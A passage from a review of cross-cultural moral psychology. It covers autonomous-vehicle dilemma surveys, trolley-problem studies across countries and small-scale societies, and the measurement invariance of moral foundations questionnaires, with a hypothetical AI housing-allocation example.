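Whatever the format, people are most willing to ignore sex, less willing to ignore status, and much less willing to ignore age. How strongly they favor equal treatment depends on the question, and for age even the majority view does. Bigman and Gray found majorities for ignoring age with both of their wordings, while 58.8 percent of the answers in the later study by Paulo and colleagues favored saving the young. Paulo and colleagues think the difference may arise because their participants had to accept a definite rule instead of the vague idea of equal treatment. If so, some of the support for equality in the earlier studies came from people who had not considered what the car would do if it treated everyone equally.

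### What a third option could reveal about countries

Bigman and Gray acknowledge that preferences for equality may vary across cultures, and Awad and colleagues report the sliders for all users together. Neither result shows whether people in, say, Japan or Colombia want equal treatment as often as people in Britain do. This matters for interpreting the country clusters. Suppose that a share *e* of a country's respondents want age ignored and pick at random when the format forces them to choose, while everyone else favors the young. Then

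share of choices that spare the young = (1 − e) + e/2 = 1 − e/2.

If people who want age ignored split evenly when forced to choose, and everyone else saves the young, then a country where 80 percent of choices spare the young would have 40 percent who want age ignored, and a country at 70 percent would have 60 percent. But the same two figures could also come from countries where nobody wants age ignored and 20 or 30 percent would rather save the old. The weaker preference for the young in the Eastern cluster could therefore reflect greater deference to elders, as Awad and colleagues suggested, or a more common belief that age should not count. We cannot tell from forced choices which explanation is right, and the two would call for different rules.

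### Taking a side, and taking time

*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies in the United States and Denmark that used pictures modeled on the Moral Machine. In the first, a car had to kill either one pedestrian or its only passenger. Each American participant imagined being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer. Half of each group had five seconds to answer and half had thirty.

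Among participants who were hurried, 21.5 percent sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5 percent of those with more time. Perspective had a smaller effect. Participants sacrificed the pedestrian in 22.8 percent of answers given from the pedestrian's point of view, 32.4 percent from the passenger's and 30.7 percent from the observer's. People leaned toward saving themselves, but even those who imagined being the passenger mostly sacrificed the passenger. Having a driver's license and using cars often made no significant difference.

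Time pressure had a larger effect when the researchers put two passengers in the car. Among people who imagined being the lone pedestrian, 4.3 percent of the hurried and 60.0 percent of the unhurried chose the pedestrian's death. These percentages are rough because each condition had only about 50 people, but those who imagined being passengers or observers also sacrificed the pedestrian much more often when they were unhurried. Frank and colleagues conclude that people who answer quickly follow a simple rule against harming an innocent person in the street, while people who have time weigh the number of lives.

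The way the researchers selected participants weakens this conclusion. They excluded people in the hurried group who took longer than seven seconds and people in the unhurried group who took less, which removed 198 of the 807 participants in the first study. This removed the fastest people from the unhurried group but not from the hurried one. If people who naturally decide quickly also tend to spare pedestrians, these exclusions would produce a gap between the groups even if time pressure had no effect.

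Where the passenger sat in the picture also affected people's choices. Among participants who imagined being the passenger, 18.4 percent sacrificed the pedestrian when the passenger sat in the front and 44.9 percent when the passenger sat in the back, though the car was driving itself in both cases. Frank and colleagues think people blame whoever sits where a driver would.

Two further results don't fit the Moral Machine. Replacing one of the two adult passengers with a child made no significant difference to whom participants saved. And participants sacrificed a pedestrian who crossed at a red light slightly less often than one on an ordinary crosswalk, although this result barely reached statistical significance. In these studies the other potential victim was always a passenger, whereas the Moral Machine could set lawful pedestrians directly against unlawful ones, and that contrast may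 have made lawfulness more salient. (Frank and colleagues expected the child to matter because their participants were American. They misread the Moral Machine as showing that Asian respondents valued older people more.)

### Distributing small risks

Decisions on the road usually involve small risks rather than certain death. A car that moves a little to the left to give a cyclist more room, for example, also moves closer to oncoming traffic. Krügel (2024), in the dissertation *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argues that research on crash dilemmas and vehicle engineering each leave out half of this problem. In the dilemmas, a collision is certain and only its severity is in question, while engineers mostly try to make collisions less likely. Reducing the chance of a collision can conflict with reducing the harm. A one-in-two risk of killing one person means 0.5 expected deaths,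 and a one-in-three risk of killing two people means about 0.67, so the option with the lower chance of an accident has more expected deaths.

In four experiments on crash dilemmas reported in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021), most participants programmed their car to save five pedestrians rather than its driver, but their choice depended on the risk of injury they perceived.

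Krügel and Uhl (2024), in an article also titled *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, measured how people trade off the two aims. They showed a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany a yellow self-driving car between two other road users. Each participant saw one traffic situation and moved the yellow car left or right to one of 99 positions. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone in the vehicles involved. Red bars on the screen showed the probability of a collision, which was lowest in the middle and rose ever more steeply toward either side.

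When each of the other cars had one passenger, people on average left the yellow car in the middle. When one car had more passengers than the other, they gave the fuller car more room. If they had cared only about avoiding collisions, they would always have left the yellow car in the middle. The shift was modest. By the study's regression estimates, the yellow car ended up roughly ten positions from the middle when there were five passengers on one side and one on the other.

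Participants behaved much the same way when they had to imagine sitting in the yellow car. This was a surprise because in 2016, in surveys where deaths were certain, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan had found that people approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers for the greater good but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. Researchers call this conflict the social dilemma of autonomous vehicles. To check that participants had not misunderstood, Krügel and Uhl followed up with 108 of them and found that 92 percent knew the middle was the safest place for the yellow car.

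People may not be equally generous in both roles, even though the difference was not significant. The response to extra passengers was 2.17 positions per unit of imbalance when the car was empty and 1.62 when the participant was inside, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a much larger drop. Moving an imaginary car also had no real consequences for participants, and a tiny risk is easier to accept than certain death.

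In their preprint *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) put these questions to almost 11,000 people in eight culturally different countries. In every country, the vast majority weighed the probability of an accident against its severity rather than simply minimizing the probability. The weight they gave to each hardly differed between countries. The social dilemma disappeared everywhere, and in no country did people give cyclists more protection than their greater vulnerability would justify. Krügel and Uhl conclude that a global consensus is easier to reach on the ethics of risk than on the ethics of crashing.

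The study has nearly 1,400 participants per country on average, enough to detect fairly small national differences. But the countries may have agreed more because of what the questions were about than because they were framed in terms of risk. The agreement concerns cyclists, the car's own passengers, and the probability and severity of accidents. In the Moral Machine, countries also agreed on sparing more lives, and they differed most on age and status. Risk questions might produce similar disagreement if one car carried a child and the other a pensioner. Researchers would have to ask the same people about the same victims in both formats to show that the risk format itself increases agreement between countries.

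### Trust in a car's moral programming

A person can approve of a rule and still not trust a car that follows it. In *Trust in Moral Machines*, Teychenié, Cloarec and Meyer-Waarden (2026) recruited 300 people each in the United States, Mexico and China, one country from each Moral Machine cluster. They told participants about a car and varied whether it needed a human driver to supervise it or drove itself completely, whether it was programmed to protect its passengers or to limit total harm (the utilitarian option), and whether the accident was mild or severe. Participants then rated how much they trusted the car's performance.

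In the United States and Mexico, utilitarian programming increased the fully autonomous car's trust advantage when the accident was severe. In China, it increased that advantage only when the accident was mild, and it reduced trust when the accident was severe. The direction of the effect differed between countries, which rarely happened in the Moral Machine. The split also doesn't match the three clusters, since Americans and Mexicans responded alike but belong to different ones.

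This is a delicate pattern to draw from samples of this size. Three factors with two levels each make eight conditions, so there were about 37 or 38 people per condition in each country. The test asks whether the effect of programming on the autonomy advantage changes with severity, which requires comparing all eight averages at once. If ratings within a condition have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of that comparison is about

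σ × √(8 / 37.5) ≈ 0.46σ,

and an estimate has to exceed roughly 0.9σ to be statistically significant at the usual level. Studies that can detect only large effects tend to exaggerate the ones they find. Teychenié and colleagues did find the interaction in all three countries, which is some reassurance, but they attribute its reversal in China to cultural worldviews on the basis of one country per cluster. China differs from the United States and Mexico in many other ways, including people's experience with self-driving cars and the news they see about accidents. A second collectivist country with a different car market would help to separate these explanations.

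## Dilemmas about human agents across countries and small-scale societies

When people judge a driverless car that sacrifices one person to save several, they may be reacting to the car or to the sacrifice. Teychenié and colleagues found that utilitarian programming lowered Chinese participants' trust in a car when the accident was severe, but those participants may have distrusted anyone who made such choices, human or machine. To find out, researchers need to know how people in the same country judge a person who does the same thing, and studies of human agents provide this baseline.

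### Three trolley cases

Many of these studies use the trolley problem, which the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed between the 1960s and the 1980s. A runaway boxcar will kill five people on the track unless a bystander saves them at the cost of one life. In Switch, the bystander diverts the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person. In Loop, the side track leads back toward the five, and the boxcar stops only because it hits the person standing there. In Footbridge, the bystander pushes a large person off a bridge, and the body slows the boxcar.

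The dilemmas involve the same number of deaths but differ in how the one person dies. In Switch the death is a side effect, because the five would survive even if the side track were empty. In Footbridge the death is the means of saving the five. Under the doctrine of double effect, a principle in ethics and law, a harm may be permissible as an unintended side effect of doing good but not as the means to it. Footbridge also requires personal force, because the bystander has to push someone. Loop requires no personal force, and people find it hard to say whether the bystander intends the death or only foresees it. Most driverless-car dilemmas are closest to Switch.

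*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) presented all three cases to visitors in a separate part of the Moral Machine website. Visitors saw the situation described in pictures and a short text, and answered what "the man in blue" should do. The researchers analyzed the answers of 70,000 people, with at least 200 from each country.

| Case | Role of the one death | Personal force | Average share favoring sacrifice |
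|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Side effect | No | 81% |
| Loop | Disputed | No | 72% |
| Footbridge | Means | Yes | 51% |

All 42 countries had the same ordering. An earlier project, Many Labs 2, found that slightly more people favored sacrifice in Loop than in Switch in two of 19 countries. But those samples had a median of only 39 people per case. If different people answer each case, a true gap of nine percentage points will appear reversed about one time in six in samples that small.

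Average acceptance of sacrifice differed considerably among countries. Within Asia, it was highest in Vietnam and lowest in China. Americans were among the most accepting in the West, so earlier studies that compared the United States with China or Japan probably exaggerated the gap between East and West. Some of the variation between countries is noise, which should shrink as samples get larger. Differences in the gap between Switch and Loop did shrink this way, but the gap between Loop and Footbridge still varied widely among countries with large samples, so cultures probably do differ in how they judge the push.

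As in the main Moral Machine experiment, the sample is self-selected, and men, young people and college graduates are overrepresented. A 2012 survey by Ahlenius and Tännsjö is a useful check because it used random samples of 1,000 people. It found that 81 percent of Americans and 52 percent of Chinese would act in Switch, compared with 39 and 22 percent in Footbridge (cited in Jiang and Harvey, 2025, *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*). The ordering of the two dilemmas and the gap between the two countries therefore don't depend on who visits a website. The percentages themselves may well depend on it, since the Americans' 39 percent for Footbridge is far below the website's average of 51 percent, though attitudes could also have changed between the surveys.

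Awad and colleagues think basic cognitive processes explain a universal ordering better than cultural norms do. Jiang and Harvey object that Awad and colleagues give no evidence for this. The objection seems right, because a norm that every country shares would produce the same ordering. For example, all societies restrict violence between people, and children everywhere may learn that pushing someone to their death is worse than flipping a switch.

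### Relational mobility

To explain the differences in level, Awad and colleagues turned to relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can leave old relationships and form new ones. Earlier experiments had found that people who endorse sacrifice in trolley dilemmas seem less trustworthy and less attractive as partners. Seeming untrustworthy does more harm where lost friends are hard to replace, so people in those societies should be more reluctant to endorse sacrifice, either because they keep the opinion to themselves or because it becomes unthinkable to them. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the opposite prediction is also reasonable. Where people can easily change partners, they have to compete to be chosen, so a reputation for trustworthiness could matter more.

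The data fit the first prediction better. Across the 23 countries in the analysis, relational mobility correlated with acceptance of sacrifice at 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge. The association remained when the researchers controlled for individualism, national income and religiosity.

This is still a small test. The 95 percent confidence interval for Loop runs from 0.20 to 0.79, so the true correlation could be weak or strong. The result also depends mostly on the Asian countries, of which there were only six, judging by the reported p-values. The correlations there were 0.95, 0.83 and 0.93. The other 17 countries cluster at the high end of both relational mobility and acceptance, so they provide little evidence of how one changes with the other. The doubts about the Moral Machine's country correlations, such as shared history and unmeasured differences between countries,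 are stronger here because there are so few countries.

The proposed mechanism also has gaps. The experiments on trustworthiness took place in Western societies with high relational mobility, so they don't show that people in Japan or Korea trust someone less for endorsing sacrifice. Visitors answered on a website, where their friends could not see their choices, so if social pressure explains the result, it probably changed what people believed and not just what they were willing to admit.

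### Acting and expecting others to approve

Jiang and Harvey asked 94 English and 94 Chinese participants directly about other people's opinions. Participants read versions of Switch and Footbridge in their own language, with "you" as the bystander. In half of the dilemmas, anyone the train hit would die, and in the other half, they would be severely injured but with no lasting consequences. Participants estimated how many people out of 100 would find it morally acceptable to act, and then how likely they would be to act themselves, from 0 to 100 percent.

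English and Chinese participants both gave higher ratings for Switch than for Footbridge, and whether the victims would die or recover made no detectable difference. Both groups also gave higher ratings for how acceptable others would find acting than for how likely they themselves were to act. Average ratings across conditions ranged from 25 to 62 among the English participants and from 20 to 55 among the Chinese.

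The two groups did not differ significantly in how many people they expected to approve, with a gap of 0.10 standard deviations. But Chinese participants were 0.28 standard deviations less likely to act themselves. Jiang and Harvey suggest that Chinese participants gave more weight to the people who would disapprove. This would fit the relational mobility hypothesis, but the study did not measure how much participants cared about disapproval. Participants who think a bystander has no right to intervene would give the same answers. In an earlier study, that belief was the most common reason Chinese participants gave for not acting in Switch.

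The difference between the groups is also statistically fragile. The gap between expected approval and willingness to act was larger among the Chinese participants, but this difference barely reached significance (p = 0.042). The follow-up comparisons treat each person's four answers as if they came from four different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The Chinese participants were on average 13 years younger than the English participants and included more women.

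### Personal force and intention in 45 countries

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, tested which features of Footbridge make the killing less acceptable. They repeated American experiments from 2009, this time with 27,502 people in 45 countries, which they grouped into the Moral Machine's Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. The experiments varied whether the agent used personal force and whether the death was a means or a side effect. Participants rated how acceptable the killing was from one to nine, once in a trolley story and once in a similar story about a speedboat and drowning people.

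Personal force made killing less acceptable in all three clusters. In the trolley story, it lowered ratings by 0.85 points in the Eastern cluster, 1.10 in the Southern and 0.59 in the Western. Killing as a means was also less acceptable everywhere than killing as a side effect. According to the review *Beyond Trolleyology*, people in each of the 45 countries were more willing to endorse sacrifice in Switch than in Footbridge, which agrees with the ordering Awad and colleagues found.

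The American experiments had also found an interaction, in which personal force mattered more when the death was a means. In the Western cluster, the effect of force was 1.23 points larger in that case. The difference was 1.00 in the Southern cluster and practically zero in the Eastern. Bago and colleagues judged the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit models with and without an effect, and counted a factor above 10 as strong evidence. The Bayes factor was 9.4 for the Southern cluster and 0.6 for the Eastern, so both results are inconclusive.

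The evidence does not show that the interaction is peculiar to the West. Bago and colleagues had planned for 1,800 people per cluster in this test but had only 690 in the Southern cluster and 323 in the Eastern after excluding 81 percent of all participants, most often because they already knew such dilemmas. When the researchers analyzed everyone, they found strong evidence of the interaction in all three clusters for the trolley story, but only in the Western cluster for the speedboat story. Confusion may partly explain this. About 19 percent of Eastern participants found the dilemmas confusing, compared with 9 percent of Western ones, and the speedboat story was originally written for Americans.

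Bago and colleagues also predicted that the combination of force and intention would affect people in collectivist cultures more strongly, because they tend to report more guilt and shame, and that these people would accept sacrifice less often overall. The data supported neither prediction. For the first, however, the Bayes factors were 1.2 and 0.9, so the data could hardly distinguish an effect from no effect. An unplanned analysis without exclusions found moderate evidence for the first prediction in the speedboat story, but the researchers urge caution. They did not test relational mobility. Doing so with their data would be a good check on a result that depends so heavily on six Asian countries.

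### Accidents and deliberate harm in small-scale societies

Participants in these large studies mostly had internet access and a good education. Small-scale societies are communities of foragers, herders or small farmers who live largely outside states and markets, and studying them is a harder test of any claim about humans in general. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes one trolley study in which indigenous people from the remote Yalimo valley in Indonesian Papua endorsed sacrifice less than Canadians did.

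Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, studied whether people judge deliberate harm more harshly than accidental harm. They interviewed 322 people in eight small-scale societies and two Western communities, Los Angeles and rural Storozhnitsa. Each person heard four stories, about someone who hit a man, poisoned a village well, took another person's bag or ate forbidden food. Some stories stated whether the act was deliberate or accidental, while others gave the character a motive for or against it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the character's reputation.

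Across all ten societies, intent raised the odds of a harsher rating about fivefold. The effect was largest in the two Western communities and was not significant overall on Yasawa, an island in Fiji, or among the Himba, herders in Namibia. For theft and poisoning, intent mattered a great deal in Los Angeles but little or not at all on Yasawa, among the Himba, and among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania.

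In a second set of stories, a man hit someone for various reasons. In every society, self-defense and the need to reach a bucket of water to put out a fire counted as excuses. Insanity and honest mistakes were strong excuses in the Western communities but not on Yasawa. No society excused the man for sincerely believing that hitting a weak person would toughen him up. Barrett and colleagues conclude that people in every society consider reasons for acting in some way, but they don't claim that intent plays much the same role everywhere.

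The study had about 32 people per society, so it could easily have missed a small effect, and the non-significant result on Yasawa does not show that there was none. But in a later experiment, McNamara and colleagues also found that indigenous Fijians on Yasawa judged accidental harm more harshly than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did. Studies of machines need this kind of baseline, because if Yasawans blamed a malfunctioning machine more than Californians did, the reason might be that they judge all accidents more severely.

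In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) return to these data with a different emphasis. They argue that the role of intent varies mainly between situations within a society, and that no society simply ignores people's minds. They suggest, for instance, that people who depend on scarce water may consider it reckless to put anything in a well, and so blame even someone who poisons it by accident. These people would then agree with Californians that reasonable mistakes are excusable, but disagree about which mistakes are reasonable.

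Their statistical argument is weaker. They point out that societies varied about twice as much in how harshly they judged each story as in the effect of intent. But how harshly a society judges theft or poisoning is separate from how much weight it gives to intent. In the original model, the effect of intent varied about equally between societies (a variance of 0.26) and between stories (0.25). With that variance between societies, intent would raise the odds of a harsher rating about threefold in a society one standard deviation below the average and about eightfold in a society one standard deviation above it. Culture and situation both matter, and these data do not show that either matters more.

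Ethnographic evidence supports the broader point that the weight people give to intent depends on the situation. In Madagascar, Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that people expect incest to bring catastrophe on the community even if the couple did not know they were related. Yet the same people distinguish clearly between killing a neighbor's chicken by accident and doing it on purpose. In experiments that Barrett and Saxe review, Americans also tended to disregard intent when judging people who broke a speed limit, and American students held a truck driver to a stricter standard of liability for an accident when the trip was for business.

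## Moral foundations questionnaires across nations

Trolley dilemmas are about who may be killed to save whom, but many moral rules have nothing to do with killing. Among Brahmins in India, it is considered immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because this breaks the purity practices that surround a death. The psychologists Haidt and Joseph proposed moral foundations theory in 2004 as an attempt to list the basic concerns behind all moral rules. Psychologists have measured these concerns with questionnaires in dozens of cultures. The scores might help explain why people in different countries want different things from machines, if a score means the same thing in each country.

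### What a foundation is

The theory makes four claims, according to *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*. People are born with a "first draft" of morality, and their culture edits it. Their moral reactions begin as gut feelings, which they justify afterwards. Morality has several foundations because our ancestors faced several recurring problems in living together.

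In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) give five criteria for counting a concern as a moral foundation. People must apply it when judging third parties, and they must react to violations with immediate feelings. It must be widespread among cultures, though not necessarily universal. There must be evidence that humans are innately prepared for it, and evolutionary theory must already offer an explanation of it. A questionnaire for adults mainly provides evidence of how widespread a concern is, and cannot show that it is innate.

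Moral foundations theory originally had five foundations. Care and fairness protect individuals from harm and unjust treatment. Loyalty, authority and purity hold groups together. Purity covers bodily and spiritual contamination.

The first Moral Foundations Questionnaire, from 2011, has six items for each foundation. For three of them, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to right and wrong, such as whether someone suffered emotionally or failed to respect authority. For the other three, they agree or disagree with a statement, such as that disgusting acts are wrong even if they harm nobody. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) reprints many of the items, including one meant to identify careless respondents, who may rate being good at math as highly relevant to right and wrong.

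A foundation's score is the sum or average of its six items. In a Norwegian version with answers from one to six, someone who answers 5, 6, 5, 4, 6 and 5 on the care items scores 31 out of 36. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) summarizes the answers of 1,282 Norwegians from a web panel, who scored five to seven points lower on the three group concerns than on care and fairness. Care and fairness correlated at 0.61, and the group concerns correlated with each other at 0.64 to 0.67. Correlations between the two sets were only 0.08 to 0.37, so the distinction between individual and group concerns is visible in the Norwegian data.

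### Two verdicts on the original questionnaire

Comparing countries by their scores requires measurement invariance. Two teams tested a 20-item short form of the questionnaire for invariance and reached seemingly opposite conclusions. Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, concluded from data on 30 societies that the five foundations appear in both WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures. The other team tested the form in 27 countries and found no five-foundation model that worked across them. Atari and colleagues cite this result among their reasons for writing a new questionnaire.

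The 27-country test surveyed between 139 and 411 people per country, recruited through universities and colleges. It divided the countries into three sets of nine, so that a model adjusted in one set could be checked in the next. In all nine countries of the first set, the standard model estimated a correlation above 1 between at least two foundations, which is impossible and suggests that the answers did not contain five separate concerns. The test then grouped the items by how people answered them, and only 10 of the 20 items went mainly with the foundation they were written for.

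The adjusted model ran without errors in six of the nine countries in the second set. The researchers measured its fit using the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 if a model reproduces the relations among the items perfectly and 0 if it does no better than assuming the items are unrelated. A common standard is 0.95. The CFI was 0.87 when only the structure had to be the same in the six countries, 0.82 when the loadings also had to be equal, and 0.62 when the intercepts did too. In the third set, the model ran in only two of nine countries.

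The two teams tested different things. As Atari and colleagues point out, Doğruyol and colleagues divided their societies into two categories, WEIRD and non-WEIRD, so differences among the countries in a category can average out. The team that used the 27-country survey first fitted the model in each country separately, and tested invariance only if the model ran in more than half of the countries in a set. Models also fail more often in small samples, but that is probably not the whole explanation, because two other questionnaires in the same survey came much closer to invariance.

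The two studies conflict less in their results than in their conclusions. Doğruyol and colleagues also found that the items' loadings differ between WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures, so their data meet the first condition for invariance but not the second. Country averages are comparable only if all three conditions hold, so neither study supports ranking countries by their scores.

Researchers still dispute whether people everywhere distinguish the five concerns. Further evidence suggests that the short form of the questionnaire is a poor tool for finding out. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, gave a Dutch translation to 1,496 students and also did not find the five foundations, so the problem is not confined to non-Western countries.

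### Splitting fairness in two

Atari and colleagues wrote new items instead of revising the old ones. They cut 116 candidates to 36 through surveys in India, the United States, Iran, Ecuador, China and then 19 other nations. Respondents now rate how well each statement describes them, from one to five. The team also avoided items like an old purity item that mentioned God, which partly measured whether the respondent was religious.

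The biggest change is that the new questionnaire replaces fairness with two foundations, equality and proportionality. Equality is the concern that people should receive the same treatment and outcomes, and proportionality is the concern that rewards should match merit or contribution. One equality item is that society would have fewer problems if everybody's income were the same, and one proportionality item is that harder workers should end up with more money. People who would disagree with each other about both statements could have had the same fairness score on the old questionnaire.

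People who cared more about either one tended to care slightly more about the other, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale. Their correlation averaged 0.21 across the 19 nations and ranged from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates.

The definition of equality includes equal treatment, but all six equality items are about money, resources or shared rewards. A low score therefore mostly shows that someone does not want equal incomes. That person could still want a driverless car to treat men's and women's lives equally, as nearly all of Bigman and Gray's participants did when given the option.

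### How the new questionnaire did in 19 nations

For the main test, Atari and colleagues surveyed about 205 people in each of the 19 nations, recruiting them online to match the population on characteristics such as age and sex. The six-foundation model had a CFI of 0.896, still below 0.95, though two other measures of fit were within the usual limits.

To test whether averages were comparable across nations, the researchers used alignment, which looks for a solution in which most loadings and intercepts are nearly equal and a few differ a lot. A rule of thumb allows up to 25 percent to differ. Almost none of the loadings differed. With six items in 19 nations, each foundation has 114 intercepts, so at most 28 could differ. Loyalty passed with exactly 28, while purity failed with 45.

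| Foundation | Lowest national average | Highest national average | Intercepts that differed | Between-country share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Japan, 3.03 | Egypt, 4.38 | 5.3% | 14% |
| Equality | Japan, 2.27 | Egypt, 3.56 | 21.9% | 10% |
| Proportionality | Japan, 3.14 | Egypt, 4.37 | 11.4% | 15% |
| Loyalty | Japan, 2.66 | Egypt, 4.42 | 24.6% | 19% |
| Authority | Japan, 2.67 | Nigeria, 4.21 | 16.7% | 17% |
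| Purity | Ireland, 2.51 | Egypt, 4.19 | 39.5% | 31% |

The shares in the last column follow from the published averages and standard deviations. For equality, the variance between national averages is about 0.096 after subtracting sampling error, and the average variance within nations is 0.876, so the share is

0.096 / (0.096 + 0.876) ≈ 0.10.

Purity varied most between nations and rose most clearly with a nation's cultural distance from the United States, with a correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.15 to 0.25 for the other foundations. Its averages are also the least comparable between nations. But the gap between Egypt and Ireland is so large that its direction is probably right, even if its size is not. For unequal intercepts to produce the whole gap, Egyptians would have to rate the six purity items an average of 1.7 points higher than Irish people with the same attitude.

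Japan has the lowest average on five foundations and Egypt the highest on five. Japanese respondents may care less about nearly everything in the questionnaire, but they may also be more reluctant to choose the top of a scale. Agreeing with an item always raises the score for its foundation, so a habit of agreeing would raise all six scores. Alignment cannot detect this, because a shift that affects every item equally looks the same as a real difference in concern. It is safer to compare foundations within each country and then check whether these profiles differ between countries.

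Proportionality has a higher average than equality in all 19 nations, but this does not show that people everywhere prefer rewarding merit to sharing equally. Agreeing with several of the equality items means endorsing identical incomes or resources, while agreeing with a typical proportionality item only means endorsing a raise that reflects a worker's effort. Milder equality items might have reversed the order.

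The distinction between individual and group concerns had less support than in Norway. In 16 nations, all six foundations formed a single group in an analysis of which ones go together. In Ireland and New Zealand, care and equality formed one group and the other four foundations another, much as in an American sample. In Peru, equality went with purity. Atari and colleagues suggest that the separation is specific to WEIRD societies. However, Belgium, France and Switzerland also had a single group, and samples of 205 may be too small to reveal a second group.

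More recent data do not yet settle these doubts. *The immorality of too much money* (2025) used the new questionnaire in 20 nations, and in some of them people's answers to the different purity items were only loosely consistent. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency, was 0.68 in both Argentina and Belgium, just under the conventional minimum of 0.70. The survey languages match those of the earlier 19-nation study, so the samples may overlap. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) is a published plan to test a German version on about 1,200 people. A sample that large would show the questionnaire's structure in one country much more clearly.

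### Sex, politics and religion

Between 69 and 90 percent of the variance in each foundation is among people within the same nation. If scores follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen people from the same nation differ by about 1.1 points on equality, nearly as much as the averages of Japan and Egypt do.

Sex explains little of this. Women scored 0.16 points higher than men on equality and 0.09 higher on purity, while men scored 0.09 higher on proportionality and 0.06 higher on loyalty and authority. The difference in care was not significant. Atari and colleagues argue that looking at one foundation at a time misses the overall difference, so they also calculated the distance between the average man and the average woman on all six at once. After corrections for small samples and measurement error, the distance averaged about one standard deviation, which they call large. This estimate deserves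 caution because it depends heavily on the corrections, which raised the figure for Mexico from 0.56 to 2.13 and lowered the one for France from 0.46 to 0.36.

Political views matter more. For each step to the right on a ten-point scale, people scored about 0.06 points lower on equality and 0.05 higher on proportionality, a difference of roughly half a point on each foundation from one end of the scale to the other. People at both political extremes tended to score higher on equality than those in the middle, so the relationship is not a straight line.

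The differences between religious groups are as large as those between nations, at least for purity. People with no religion averaged 2.45 on purity, Christians 3.21 and Muslims 3.94. Religious affiliation accounts for 46 percent of the variance in purity, compared with 31 percent for country. It also accounts for slightly more of the variance than country does in loyalty and authority, but less in care and proportionality.

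Atari and colleagues conclude that moral values differ more between religions than between nations. Their data cannot separate religion from nationality well, because more than four fifths of the Muslims came from Egypt, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. They also report that variation between religions was six times as large as variation between nations (a standard deviation of 2.16 compared with 0.36). But that analysis appears to predict how religious people were, not how they scored on the foundations. A large difference was almost guaranteed, because one of the three religious groups was people with no religion.

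### Equal shares or contribution: an AI that allocates housing

To link these scores to judgments about machines, researchers need the same people to complete the questionnaire and judge a machine's behavior. *D3CODE* (2024) comes close. Participants from different cultures rated how offensive pieces of text were and then completed the new questionnaire, so researchers can relate, for example, a concern for purity to what people would want an AI filter to catch. But the participants judged the text, not an AI system's behavior.

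Suppose a city has 100 subsidized apartments and 400 households that qualify for them, and an AI system decides who lives in them and when. Under an equal-shares rule, it gives every household an apartment for one year in four. Under a contribution rule, it gives more years to households that have worked and paid taxes for longer. Atari and colleagues did not ask about housing or machines, so any prediction about this case from their data is an inference.

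A population that scores high on equality and low on proportionality should approve of equal shares and object that the contribution rule favors people who already had steady work. A population with the reverse scores should find equal shares unfair because they don't reflect each household's effort.

Real populations are harder to interpret because people can score high on both proportionality and equality. Egyptians have the highest average on both foundations, so they might object to either rule. The gap between the two averages is a better guide. It is smallest in Switzerland (3.84 for proportionality and 3.27 for equality, a gap of 0.57) and largest in Nigeria (4.14 and 2.90, a gap of 1.24). Within each country, individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 1.1.

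To predict preferences from these gaps, we have to assume how large a person's gap must be before they prefer the contribution rule. If individual gaps follow a bell curve and the threshold is 0.9, the average gap across the 19 nations, then 62 percent of Nigerians and 38 percent of Swiss people would prefer it. If the threshold is zero, 87 and 70 percent would. We can therefore predict from the scores that the contribution rule would be more popular in Nigeria, but not which rule a majority would choose in either country. Under these two thresholds, between 13 and 38 percent of people in each country would disagree with the majority.

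Some evidence suggests that the scores predict opinions on distribution. In surveys of people mostly from the United States, Atari and colleagues found that equality scores correlated at 0.56 with support for redistributing wealth, and proportionality scores at 0.50 with a preference for allocating by merit. But equality scores also correlated at 0.42 with the preference for merit, so someone who wants equal shares may object less to dividing by contribution than the foundation's name suggests.

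Both rules also ignore need. The average score for care is higher than for equality in all 19 nations, and many people might want the AI to give a family with a seriously ill child an apartment for all four years. A survey that offered only equal shares and contribution would miss this, much as the Moral Machine missed the wish for equal treatment. A proper test would give Nigerian and Swiss participants the questionnaire and all three rules (equal shares, contribution and need), and tell a random half that a city official, not an AI system, makes the allocation.

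## Cooperation as a candidate for universal morality

According to morality-as-cooperation, the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry's rival to moral foundations theory, moral rules are solutions to problems of cooperation that recur throughout human life. The theory derives its list of moral concerns from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others do. Cooperation here includes any arrangement that leaves both sides better off than they would otherwise be. For example, two herders who want the same pasture could fight, and both might be badly hurt. If they let whoever arrived first keep it, even the loser avoids injury, so respect for property counts as cooperation.

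### Seven kinds of cooperative act

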